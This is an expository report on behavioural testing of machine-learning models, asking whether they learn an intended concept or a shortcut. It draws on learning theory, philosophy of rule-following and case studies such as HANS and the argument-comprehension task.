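# Behavioural test suites for checking whether a model grasped a concept

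## What it means to test a concept from the outside

In a behavioural test, the tester gives a machine-learning model inputs and looks only at its outputs, not its inner workings. This report covers behavioural tests meant to find out whether a model has grasped a concept or has only learned to give the right answers on the examples its trainers happened to choose.

Developers rarely write down for a model what counts as spam, a threat or a lie. They train it on examples labelled with the right answers until its own answers match. To check whether it has learned the rule they had in mind, they usually test it on similar examples, but a model can get all of these right while following a different rule.

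### Concepts as sorting rules

Here, "concept" means only a rule that sorts cases into those that fall under a word and those that do not. This matches its use in learning theory, the mathematical study of learning from examples. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, defines a concept as a function f that gives every case in some set X a 1 or a 0. Equivalently, the concept is the subset of cases that get a 1. So two descriptions that pick out exactly the same cases describe the same concept, however different they sound.

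Philosophers disagree about what it means to have a concept. On one view described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), having the concept of a cat means being able to tell cats from non-cats and to draw certain inferences about cats. Other views identify concepts with symbols in the mind or with the meanings of words. Philosophers also disagree about whether everyday concepts have sharp definitions. "Bachelor" seems to mean "unmarried man", but few such definitions have survived scrutiny. People also treat apples as more typical fruit than plums, which a list of conditions doesn't explain. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, acknowledge at the outset that there is no single standard for what concepts are.

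The sorting rule is a working definition, and it is useful because a model's answers can contradict it. It works less well for vague words, because a test author has to decide where to draw the line or leave out the cases close to it, which are called boundary cases.

The intended rule is the one the teacher or test author wants the model to learn. A shortcut is a different rule that agrees with the intended one on the training examples and on ordinary test items. For example, a model that recognises cows by the grass they stand on has learned a shortcut. Some animals apparently learn shortcuts too. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) retells a laboratory story about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences of colour, although rats have very poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and they lost the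 ability once the experimenters controlled for smell.

### An invented lesson in deception

Suppose a company wants its model to recognise "deceiving someone". Its staff write 2,000 short stories, half deceptive and half honest, discarding any that are unclear. In every deceptive story, a character says something they know is false and wants the hearer to believe it. The hearer has not agreed to this and does believe it. Out of habit, the writers also use "secretly" or a similar word in every deceptive story. In the honest stories, every statement is true, nobody tries to mislead anyone, nobody ends up mistaken, and no such word appears. The model is trained on 1,600 of the stories and then classifies the other 400 without error.

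At least four rules would have produced that result:

- The intention rule, which is the intended one: someone intends to make another person believe something false without that person's consent.
- The false-statement rule: the story contains a false statement.
- The cue-word rule: the story contains a word such as "secretly".
- The outcome rule: someone ends up mistaken.

The intention rule is close to one that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has adopted. Its constitution, which sets out how it wants the models to behave, describes deception as "attempting to create false beliefs in someone's mind" that the person has not consented to and would not consent to if they understood what was happening. The document explicitly covers deception through technically true statements and selective emphasis, so the false-statement rule would not be an adequate substitute.

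Some of the rival rules are defensible, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) quotes a dictionary definition of deceiving, "to cause to believe what is false", that is very close to the outcome rule. Many philosophers reject this definition because it counts people who are merely mistaken as deceivers, but some hold that one can deceive by accident. The traditional philosophical definition requires both intention and success, so an attempt that the hearer sees through is not deception. Under the company's intention rule, a failed attempt still counts. A teacher has to pick one of these rules, and a behavioural test then measures agreement with that choice. A model that had learned the outcome rule would have missed the lesson, even though that rule has respectable defenders.

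Three further stories pull the rules apart. The first two adapt examples from the same encyclopedia entry.

In the misleading true statement, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary replies that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she also went on a date with him last night. John concludes, as she hoped, that she has not seen him. In the honest mistake, Steffi tells Paul that there is no philosophy talk on Friday. She believes it and Paul believes her, but there is a talk. In the surprise party, friends secretly plan a party for Dana. They tell her nothing false, and she has not thought about the weekend, so she does not know about the plan but is not mistaken about anything.

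| Story | Intention rule (intended) | False-statement rule | Cue-word rule | Outcome rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive training stories | deceptive | deceptive | deceptive | deceptive |
| Honest training stories | not deceptive | not deceptive | not deceptive | not deceptive |
| Misleading true statement | deceptive | not deceptive | not deceptive | deceptive |
| Honest mistake | not deceptive | deceptive | not deceptive | deceptive |
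| Surprise party | not deceptive | not deceptive | deceptive | not deceptive |

No single story exposes every shortcut. Mary's reply exposes the false-statement and cue-word rules, but a model using the outcome rule gets it right for the wrong reason. The party exposes only the cue-word rule. Only Steffi's mistake exposes the outcome rule, so a test built from this material needs that story and at least one of the others.

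The details of the stories also matter. Suppose Dana's friends falsely tell her they will be away on Saturday, and she believes them. If she has said for years that she would love a surprise party, she has arguably consented. If she has never mentioned the subject but would be delighted once she understood, the friends are excused under Anthropic's wording but not under a strict reading of the company's shorter rule. In this boundary case, a test author who has left "consent" vague has no right answer to mark against.

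The four rules are just the candidates that are easy to name. A story can have or lack each of the four properties (the intention, the false statement, the cue word, the mistaken person), which makes sixteen combinations. The training stories fix the answer for two of them, all four present and all four absent. Either answer is possible for each of the other fourteen, so 2<sup>14</sup>, or 16,384, different rules built from these properties alone fit the training stories. Most are bizarre, and no model is likely to learn them. But the three extra stories fix the answer for only three more combinations, so 2,048 rules still fit, which is one reason why passing a test proves less than one would like.

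### Held-out accuracy and gaps in the data

The exam on the 400 stories measured held-out accuracy, the share of right answers on examples drawn from the same source as the training data but kept out of training. Held-out accuracy is good at detecting memorisation, because a model that had only stored the 1,600 training stories would do poorly on new ones. It can't help choose among the four rules, because all four score 100%. Geirhos and colleagues make the general point that only some of the rules that fit the training data also fit held-out data, but these still include shortcuts as well as the intended rule.

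The mathematics shows why. In the framework that Servedio describes, cases arrive at random from a distribution D, which fixes how often each kind of case turns up. If f is the intended rule and h is the rule the model has learned, the model's error is

error = Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)], with x drawn from D.

Held-out accuracy estimates one minus this error, so each kind of case counts in proportion to its frequency in D. If misleading true statements made up one story in a thousand, a model that got every one of them wrong would lose a tenth of a percentage point. In the invented lesson, the staff removed all such stories, so the model loses nothing. The theory offers guarantees only for cases drawn from D. Servedio compares a learner facing other cases to an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat in the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest.

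In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) use the term "systematic gaps" for kinds of case that a dataset leaves out or represents unevenly because of how it was made, which lets a simple wrong rule do well. Researchers usually collect one set of examples and split it at random into training and test sets, so any kind of case missing from the original set is missing from both. Writing more stories under the same instructions would not help the invented company either, since even two million would leave out the same kinds of case.

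Real gaps are often duller than the invented one and harder to spot. Gardner and colleagues give the example of SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for testing whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. In both the training and test parts, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in pairs where the second sentence follows from the first, but they often occur in pairs where it contradicts the first. In DROP, a set of reading-comprehension questions about numbers, the most common answer to "how many" questions is 2. Such patterns come from the habits of the people who write the items and from the choice of texts they work on.

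Newer benchmarks still have this problem, including ones about truth. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) examined the current two-answer version of TruthfulQA, a widely used test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. This version has 790 questions, each with one true and one false answer. They gave a very simple classifier six surface features of each answer, covering negation, hedging, length and word choice, but never showed it the question. It labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly, where guessing would give 50%, and 62.5% without the count of negations. Some of this is reasonable, since the natural reply to a question about a myth is often "no, that doesn't happen". Still, a model could look more truthful than it is by learning to prefer answers with a "no" in them, which is close to the cue-word rule.

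A gap in one benchmark can also carry over to another that reuses its items. In HaluEval, which tests whether models can spot made-up answers, Namjoo and colleagues found that the made-up answers averaged 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3. A later benchmark, HaluBench, took 10,000 of its 14,900 items from HaluEval. On those items, the same six features separated accurate answers from made-up ones almost perfectly, again without using the question (0.971 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). HaluBench is therefore not an independent check on HaluEval.

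### Why test behaviour alone

It is often not possible to look inside a model and see which rule it follows. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, took the idea of behavioural testing from software engineering, where testers check what a program does without knowing how its code works. This let them test commercial products from Microsoft, Google and Amazon through the paid interfaces that customers use. They could also use one set of tests for models with quite different designs and training data.

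Users also encounter a model through its behaviour. When someone asks a model whether an advertisement is deceptive, the good or harm comes from its answer. Lovering and Pavlick give a more theoretical reason for testing behaviour. They argue that whether a system has a concept depends on what it does and why, not on the details of how it stores things. Answers alone don't fully explain why a model behaves as it does, and Lovering and Pavlick conclude that questions about what causes its behaviour will need better methods for studying its internal states.

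Looking at a model's internal states does not remove gaps in the data, however. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) examined detectors that read these states and found that many tracked something that only correlated with truth in their training data, such as obedience to instructions.

Behavioural testers can choose better cases in several ways. A contrast set is a test item together with slightly edited versions of it, most of which have a different right answer. For instance, it might pair Mary's reply with a version in which she really has not seen Valentino. A capability checklist is a grid of small tests, with abilities such as handling negation as its rows and types of test as its columns. Paraphrase and perturbation tests, also known as invariance tests, change an input in a way that shouldn't affect the answer, such as renaming John and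 Mary. A compositional split divides the data so that the test part combines familiar pieces in ways the training part never does. For example, a model trained on cases where salesmen lie and doctors tell the truth might be tested on a lying doctor. In an adversarial search, people or programs look for boundary cases that the model gets wrong. Testers can also compare a model's statements about a concept with how it uses the concept. They might ask it to define "deceiving someone", then check whether its verdicts on Mary, Steffi and Dana's friends fit that definition.

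## What a pass and a failure can show

Each of these methods produces a finite list of inputs and the model's answers to them. Decades before language models existed, philosophers were arguing about how much such a list can prove.

### Plus and quus

The best-known version of the problem comes from Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets it out. Suppose someone has never added a number as large as 57. She works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic tells her that she has always used "plus" for a different function, quus:

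x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

If so, she should have answered 5. Every sum she has done fits both functions. More practice wouldn't help, because the sceptic can always move the point where the functions start to differ to just beyond the largest numbers she has added. Recalling a general instruction such as "count on from the first number" wouldn't help either, because the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way.

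Kripke's sceptic grants a speaker knowledge of every fact about her own mind and behaviour, then asks which of those facts makes it true that she meant plus rather than quus. Quus matches plus except that it gives 5 when either number is 57 or more. Testers of models only need to know which function the model's answers follow, and if they suspect quus, they can enter 68 + 57. But they can't enter every pair of numbers, so some function like quus will always fit the answers they have collected and differ from plus on pairs they haven't tested.

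One reply to the sceptic is that a person means plus if she is disposed to answer with the sum. This is close to treating a concept as a function from cases to answers, and it has difficulty accounting for very large numbers and for mistakes. Nobody is disposed to add numbers too long to take in. Simon Blackburn answers that an ordinary glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, though it would decay on the way. Paul Boghossian objects that the glass would still be the same glass when it arrived, whereas a person who could add such numbers might need a brain the size of the universe.

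Someone who forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19. If her dispositions determine which rule she follows, she has made no error, because 28 is the right answer in addition without carrying. Jared Warren suggests counting only her stable dispositions in normal conditions, when she is sober and rested. The encyclopedia questions whether anyone can specify conditions that guarantee correct answers without assuming that she means addition. Testers avoid this circularity because the intended rule comes from the teacher, but they still have to decide whether a wrong answer is a slip or a sign of another rule.

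David Lewis thought that addition is a more natural thing to mean, since quus is "worse by a disjunction". Boghossian sees no notion of naturalness that would cover both properties of objects and functions of numbers. Even if Lewis is right, his answer does little to address the worry about shortcuts. Quus is more complicated than plus, but "the story contains the word 'secretly'" is much simpler than any rule about intentions. Other philosophers deny that meaning reduces to anything more basic, which may answer the sceptic but gives a tester nothing to check.

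### The machine that looks everything up

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) raises a different worry, that a machine could always reply sensibly and still lack intelligence. Block starts from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Suppose programmers write down every possible conversation of up to an hour in which one side always replies sensibly. The machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the messages typed so far and prints the next line. It would pass any one-hour test, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal process that produces it, so no behavioural test can be sufficient.

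If a concept is only a sorting rule, a complete table of right answers has the concept. Block's complaint is then that having a concept in this sense isn't the same as being intelligent. That seems fair, but it doesn't show that the test identified the wrong rule.

The obvious objection is that the table would be too large. Block himself supposes that 10<sup>15</sup> sentences of twenty words make sense and that an hour holds a hundred of them. That gives 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence. Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, grants the logical point and asks what a physically possible machine could do. The table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Shieber estimates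 that the universe can hold about 10<sup>120</sup> bits, raises this to 10<sup>200</sup> to be generous, and assumes that English carries about one bit per character. A machine relying on memory would then run out of room after about 670 characters, less than a minute of speech. His blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) reports a later calculation that cuts this to a few seconds.

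Shieber also deals with luck. Suppose a machine can handle fewer than half of all possible conversations. If testers draw k conversations at random, the probability that it handles more than three quarters of them is below e<sup>−k/16</sup>. For 1,000 conversations that is about 1 in 10<sup>27</sup>. (For 300 he prints 1 in 10<sup>10</sup>, though his formula gives about 1 in 10<sup>8</sup>. The formula is a loose upper bound, so his argument survives.)

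McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, challenges Block's intuition instead. Nobody has to write the conversations by hand, because if a computer model of a human mind is possible, an automatic procedure could convert it into a table, much as software tools rewrite programs to run faster. McDermott argues that anyone who credits the original program with mental states should credit the table with them too, so one can't assume that the table is stupid.

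A much smaller table is enough to pass a test of a single concept. A list of the right answers to 400 test stories takes up almost no space, and a model may have memorised one if the test was in its training data. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, lists this problem, called contamination, among the reasons benchmark scores mislead. Shieber's argument about storage also doesn't rule out shortcuts, because the cue-word rule fits in a line of code. His argument about luck would help only if testers could sample from all possible inputs, but in practice they sample from the inputs someone thought to write.

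### Ruling out rival rules

On the elimination view, a test removes the rules that contradict the model's answers. Machine-teaching research, which studies how to choose good examples for a learner, has a name for what remains. *Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching* (2018) defines the version space as

H(Z) = {h in H : h(x) = y for every (x, y) in Z},

where H is the set of candidate rules and Z is a set of labelled examples. In teaching, the labels come from the teacher and the learner discards rules that don't fit. In testing, x is a test item, y is the model's answer, and the tester does the discarding. When every answer is right, the intended rule stays in the version space along with any rival that agrees with it on those items. An item on which all the candidates agree removes nothing, which is why the 400 held-out stories could not separate the four rules in the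 deception lesson.

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, asked how few examples would leave only one rule. A teaching set for a rule is a set of labelled examples that fits this rule and no other in the class. The teaching dimension of a class C is the size of the smallest teaching set for whichever rule needs the most examples:

td(C) = max over c in C of (the size of the smallest teaching set for c).

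A teaching set also works as an exam. If the model's rule is in C and the model answers every item in the intended rule's teaching set correctly, it has the intended rule. Among the four rules about deception, Steffi's honest mistake and Mary's misleading true statement form a teaching set for the intention rule. The surprise party alone is a teaching set for the cue-word rule.

The exam never needs more items than there are rivals, since one item is enough to expose each rival. It can often be shorter, because a good item exposes several rivals at once. Goldman and Kearns show that finding the shortest exam is equivalent to minimum set cover, a standard computer science problem where the goal is to cover a collection of things with as few sets as possible. Here the things to cover are the rivals, and each item corresponds to the set of rivals it would expose.

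All this assumes a short list of rivals. Suppose there are n possible inputs and the model might have learned any yes-or-no labelling of them. There are 2<sup>n</sup> such rules. Each tested input halves the number that fit, so 2<sup>n−m</sup> remain after m inputs. With one input untested, two rules still fit, one for each answer the model might give, so identifying the rule requires testing all n. In the deception lesson, this would mean testing all sixteen combinations of properties, and even that assumes no fifth property matters.

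A much smaller class can be just as hard. Goldman and Kearns consider one rule that accepts all n inputs and n other rules that each reject a different input. Each input rules out only one of the other rules, so confirming the first rule again takes all n inputs. Removing that rule from the class lowers the teaching dimension to 1, because each remaining rule can be identified by the one input it rejects. A tester can therefore prove a suspected exception with one item, but needs all n to prove that there are no exceptions.

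What a pass proves depends on which misunderstandings are possible, and testers can't learn that from the test itself. Exams for people can be short because teachers know how students usually misunderstand a subject. They can therefore rely on a few keystone questions, which only someone who has the concept would answer correctly. Testers have to decide how far this experience applies to models. A plausible shortcut that nobody has thought of matters more here than an oddity like quus.

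### How much a pass should change one's mind

Elimination also assumes that a model never slips. *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (2013) treats elimination as a special case of Bayesian updating, the standard method for revising probabilities given evidence, in which every rule that fits the examples gets equal probability and every other rule gets zero. The general method can allow for slips by giving a model that has the concept some chance of failing and a model with a shortcut some chance of passing.

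Take a tester who thinks it equally likely that a model has the concept or a particular shortcut. A model with the concept would pass a certain test 95% of the time, and one with the shortcut would pass with probability s. After a pass, the probability that the model has the concept is

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × s).

| Chance that the shortcut passes | Belief in the concept after a pass | Belief in the concept after a failure |
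|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.05 |

A test is worthless, however hard it looks, if a model using the shortcut is as likely to pass it as a model that grasped the concept. If the shortcut passes 60% of the time, a pass barely changes the tester's belief, though a failure is quite informative. If it passes only 10% of the time, one pass is strong evidence. The conclusion also depends on the tester's starting belief. If the tester initially gave the model only a 10% chance of having grasped the concept, a pass on even the strictest of these tests would raise that to 51%.

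Using several tests can make up for the weakness of each one. Each pass multiplies the odds in favour of the concept by 0.95/s, so five passes on tests that the shortcut passes 60% of the time would raise belief to 0.91. This assumes the five results are independent given the rule the model follows. If all five tests contain the same cue, a model using the shortcut will probably pass or fail all of them, so the last four results add almost no evidence.

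The figures also leave out any rival explanation the tester has overlooked. Suppose the probability that the model grasped the concept still starts at 0.5, but the remaining 0.5 is split equally between the shortcut that passes 10% of the time and an unnoticed rule that passes 95% of the time. A pass then raises the probability that the model grasped the concept to only 0.64, not the 0.90 the tester would correctly calculate without the unnoticed rule.

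A long run of passes supports a different claim, about how often the model fails. If it failed 1% of the time, the chance of 300 passes in a row would be 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 4.9%. So 300 straight passes put the failure rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives sufficient conditions for generalising from test items in this way: the items are independent of the model, they are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. Items the model saw in training violate the first condition. Three hundred rewordings of the same ten stories violate the second, and are much weaker evidence than 300 separate stories.

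Even when all the conditions hold, the bound applies only to the distribution the items came from, as held-out accuracy does. If one story in a thousand contains a misleading true statement, a model that gets every such story wrong still has a 74% chance of passing all 300 stories in a random sample.

### When a failure misleads

A false pass is a pass by a model that lacks the intended rule, and a false failure is a failure by a model that has it. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what someone knows or can do, from performance, what they do on a given occasion. Firestone (2020) applies this distinction to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, asking when an odd failure reveals a deep difference in ability and when it is only superficial.

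The pattern of errors can help distinguish a slip from a missing concept. A person who answers 28 to 19 + 19 may just have slipped. If she also answers 32 to 27 + 15 and 72 to 38 + 44, and is always right when there is nothing to carry, she is almost certainly adding without carrying. Random slips should be scattered more evenly. So when a model gives a wrong answer, testers have reason to try several new items that the suspected shortcut would also get wrong before concluding that the model lacks the concept.

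A model that has grasped a concept may still fail a test because the test also requires other skills. Suppose a model is asked to read ten stories and report how many are deceptive. It may judge all ten correctly and then miscount. Asking about each story separately would avoid this problem. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 21.1% required a specific output format, which can itself be hard for a model. They also warn that complicated instructions can hold back weaker models more than stronger ones, so an apparent difference in understanding may partly reflect how well the models follow instructions. They recommend testing the extra skills separately and letting models retry when only the format was wrong.

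Kearns mentions human labelling errors as another source of misleading scores. If 10 of 200 yes-or-no items have the wrong label, a model that applied the intended rule perfectly would score 95%. A model that scored 100% would have reproduced all ten mistakes, which suggests that it had seen the answers or learned the labellers' habitual errors. Near the top of the scale, the worse model may therefore have the higher score. A failure can also mean that the training examples did not determine the right answer, which is part of the dispute over what makes a compositional split fair.

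What a failure shows also depends on how well people would do on the same test. If careful readers agree with the answer key on only 88% of the stories, a model that scores 88% has not obviously failed. Only 32.4% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed included a human baseline. Without one, it is easy to mark a model against an ideal that people don't meet either, a bias that *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls "anthropofabulation". Cowley, Natter and colleagues argue for rigorous comparisons of people and machines on the same task in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (2022). If people also score low, the model's errors are less likely to mean that it lacks the concept, though they still matter if people will rely on the model for important decisions.

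### Whether the test measures the concept

Psychologists have long had a similar problem, because they can't observe intelligence or personality directly either. They assess a test's construct validity, which is the degree to which it measures what it is said to measure. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three accounts of construct validity.

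Denny Borsboom defends a causal account of validity, on which a test is valid only if the thing it measures exists and causes the differences in scores. A deception test would then be valid only if something in the model amounted to the concept of deception and produced the model's answers. Freiesleben thinks this requirement is too strict for now, because studies of models' inner workings have mostly identified mechanisms for narrow behaviours, such as those involving a particular place or arithmetic operation.

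The nomological account, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955, defines an ability by its place in a network of relations to other abilities and to observable results. A test is valid if its scores relate to other scores as the network predicts. For example, one might expect scores on a deception test to rise with scores on tests of tracking characters' beliefs, but to correlate only weakly with skill at spotting particular words. Freiesleben prefers this account because it gives some meaning to contested terms such as "reasoning" without requiring a matching object inside the model. Borsboom objects that few psychological terms can be defined this way. Freiesleben replies that researchers can give one model far more tests than they could give one person, which makes richer networks possible.

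Two tests' scores can be correlated across models even if the tests don't measure the same concept, because larger models tend to do better on most things. Kearns found that when researchers use standard statistical methods to extract underlying abilities from many benchmark results, those "abilities" are often proxies for model size. Kearns proposes a statistical model that accounts for size separately. Tests can also agree because they share items, as HaluEval and HaluBench do.

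The inferential account, which Samuel Messick developed and Michael Kane refined, concerns the conclusions people draw from a score. In the four-step version that Freiesleben and Zezulka describe, evaluators state a conclusion, list the conditions it depends on, gather evidence for and against those conditions, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. The invented company might begin with "the model recognises deception". One condition is that its stories include the main kinds of deception, but they contain no misleading true statements. The company would therefore have to narrow its conclusion to something like "the model can sort the kinds of story our staff write".

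Freiesleben mainly criticizes the inferential account for offering little help in working out what a complex ability is. This matters much less for a single sorting rule than for "reasoning", because the test author has to state the intended rule before marking any answers. The four steps seem the most practical guide for such tests, and the list of rival rules belongs among the conditions.

Published benchmarks often fall short of this. Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, selected the 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models, and had 29 experts answer questions about each. Of these papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so about 41% of the benchmarks had a stated and widely accepted definition. Evidence of construct validity appeared in 53.4% of the papers, and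 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Some of these judgements are debatable, since when two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

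## Models known to have learned a shortcut

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers identified specific wrong rules that language models were following and showed that ordinary tests had missed them. Most of these cases come from natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral).

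### Answering from half the question

SNLI, the dataset in which "cat" hints at a contradiction, has a more varied successor called MultiNLI, or MNLI. For both datasets, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each answer. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. Nobody can judge whether a premise implies a hypothesis without reading the premise, so the classifier should have done about as well as always giving the most common answer, which is right 34% of the time on SNLI and 35% on MNLI. Instead, it was right 67% of the time on SNLI and about 53% on MNLI.

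In a partial-input check like this one, the tester withholds something that the intended rule needs and sees whether accuracy stays well above chance. It did here because the workers had habits in how they wrote each type of hypothesis. One premise describes a woman who sells bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock. The worker wrote that she was not taking money for any of her sticks as the contradiction, and that she was selling them to help provide for her family as the neutral sentence. Across the data, "nobody" and "never" point to contradiction, while added reasons and purposes point to neutral. Entailed hypotheses tend to use general words such as "animal". SNLI's instructions may have encouraged some of this, since their worked example turned dogs into "animals" and added the purpose "to catch a stick".

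A partial-input check reveals a weakness in the benchmark, but a model that sees both sentences may not exploit it. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues split the test items into easy ones, which their classifier had got right, and hard ones, which it had got wrong. The best of three stronger models scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy items and 72.7% on its hard ones. So it probably used the cues, but it can't have relied on them alone. Some of the gap also arises because the hard set collects items whose cues point to the wrong answer. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing the cues across the answers rather than deleting the easy items. If every contradiction containing "no" were deleted, "no" would become a sign of the other two answers.

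### The word "not" in an argument test

A year later, a balanced test produced a starker result. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) had introduced a test meant to require logic and common sense. Each item contains a claim, a reason for it and two unstated assumptions, and the model must pick the assumption that makes the reason support the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

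Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, ran the test on BERT, a language model that Google had released the year before. Researchers usually trained BERT further on labelled examples of a particular task (fine-tuning). BERT's best run out of 20 scored 77%, while people without training in the task averaged 80%. In an earlier competition, only one entry had scored above 60%.

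Niven and Kao suspected that BERT was relying on cue words, especially "not". In 64% of the items, only one of the two assumptions contains "not", and picking that one is right 61% of the time. When they trained and tested BERT on the assumptions alone, without the claim or the reason, its best run scored 71%. Adding the reason raised the best score by four points, and adding the claim instead raised it by two. Niven and Kao add these gains to 71% to account for all of BERT's 77%, but the sum is not rigorous because the figures are the best runs of separate experiments.

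Niven and Kao's balanced test is better evidence. For every item, they added a copy with the claim negated, so that the other assumption became the right one. A model that uses only the assumptions has the same input both times, so it gives the same answer and gets exactly one of the two items right. After training on the original data, BERT averaged 50% on the balanced test and never exceeded 53%. Niven and Kao conclude that it had learned nothing about argument comprehension. They give no human score for the balanced test, and negating a claim can make an argument odd, but oddness alone would be unlikely to lower BERT's score to exactly what the shortcut predicts.

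### HANS and the word-overlap rules

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, guessed which shortcuts models would learn from MNLI, then built a test to expose them. In MNLI, a hypothesis that only reuses words from its premise usually follows from it. They counted 2,158 training examples that fit this pattern and 261 that break it. The exceptions make up less than a tenth of a percent of the 392,702 training examples, so getting them wrong barely affects a model's training performance. About half of the exceptions also have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, and a model could handle those with a second crude rule.

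The test, called HANS, targets three shortcuts, which McCoy and colleagues call heuristics. Each is a special case of the one above it:

- Lexical overlap: the premise implies any sentence made from its words. This wrongly takes "The doctor was paid by the actor" to imply "The doctor paid the actor".
- Subsequence: the premise implies any unbroken run of its words. This wrongly takes "The doctor near the actor danced" to imply "The actor danced".
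- Constituent: the premise implies any complete grammatical unit within it. This wrongly takes "If the artist slept, the actor ran" to imply "The artist slept".

For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 items from each template, or 30,000 in all. They chose nouns and verbs that made every sentence plausible, so a model could not pass by rejecting absurd ones. When the answer depends on how a particular verb works, they used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in the relevant constructions in MNLI. HANS merges contradiction and neutral into "not entailed", so random guessing scores 50%.

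They then tested BERT and three older models, all trained on MNLI. On the items where the heuristics are right, every model scored between 93% and 100%. On the others, they did far worse than guessing:

| Model | Ordinary MNLI test | Lexical overlap wrong | Subsequence wrong | Constituent wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA (ignores word order) | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM (reads words in order) | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
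| SPINN (uses a grammatical tree) | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

These scores are much more informative than a score of 50% would have been, because a model that is wrong almost every time is following some other rule rather than guessing. HANS can't fully identify that rule, because every hypothesis in it consists of words from its premise. A model that answered "entailed" to all sentences in this general style would get the same scores. The pattern in the training data makes the overlap rules the more likely explanation.

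People did not make the same errors. Three linguists averaged 97%, while crowd workers averaged only 76%, even after McCoy and colleagues excluded the 105 out of 200 who failed simple control questions. But these workers did about equally well whether the right answer was "entailed" (75%) or "not entailed" (77%), so the heuristics don't explain their mistakes.

McCoy and colleagues next added 30,000 new items, generated from the HANS templates, to the training data. BERT's score rose to 100%, to the nearest percent, on every part of HANS. To check whether BERT had just memorised the templates, they repeated the training five times, each time leaving out six of the thirty categories and testing on those.

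After the extra training, BERT's accuracy rose from 0% to 100% on sentence pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators", although it had trained on no examples of that kind. But it failed on passive sentences. In one run, the only passives in the training data were ones that imply the hypothesis ("The authors were supported by the tourists", so the tourists supported the authors), and BERT then accepted every false inference from a passive. In another run, the only passives were ones that don't imply the hypothesis, and BERT rejected every true inference, although it had got all of these right before the extra training. It had apparently learned a new shortcut, judging passives by their form.

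The extra training also helped somewhat outside HANS. On a separate set of comparisons, such as whether one animal being nastier than another implies the reverse, BERT's accuracy on the false inferences rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

### One hundred copies of the same model

All of these HANS scores for BERT come from single training runs. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. Every run started from the same BERT weights. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT, both set by a random seed.

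On ordinary MNLI items, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of copies gave the same answer to 93% of the items on average. On the HANS items where the lexical overlap heuristic fails, their scores ranged from 5% to 55%, and on the subset with swapped subjects and objects, from 0% to 66%. Someone choosing between the copies by held-out accuracy could not have known which ones could tell "the doctor visited the lawyer" from "the lawyer visited the doctor".

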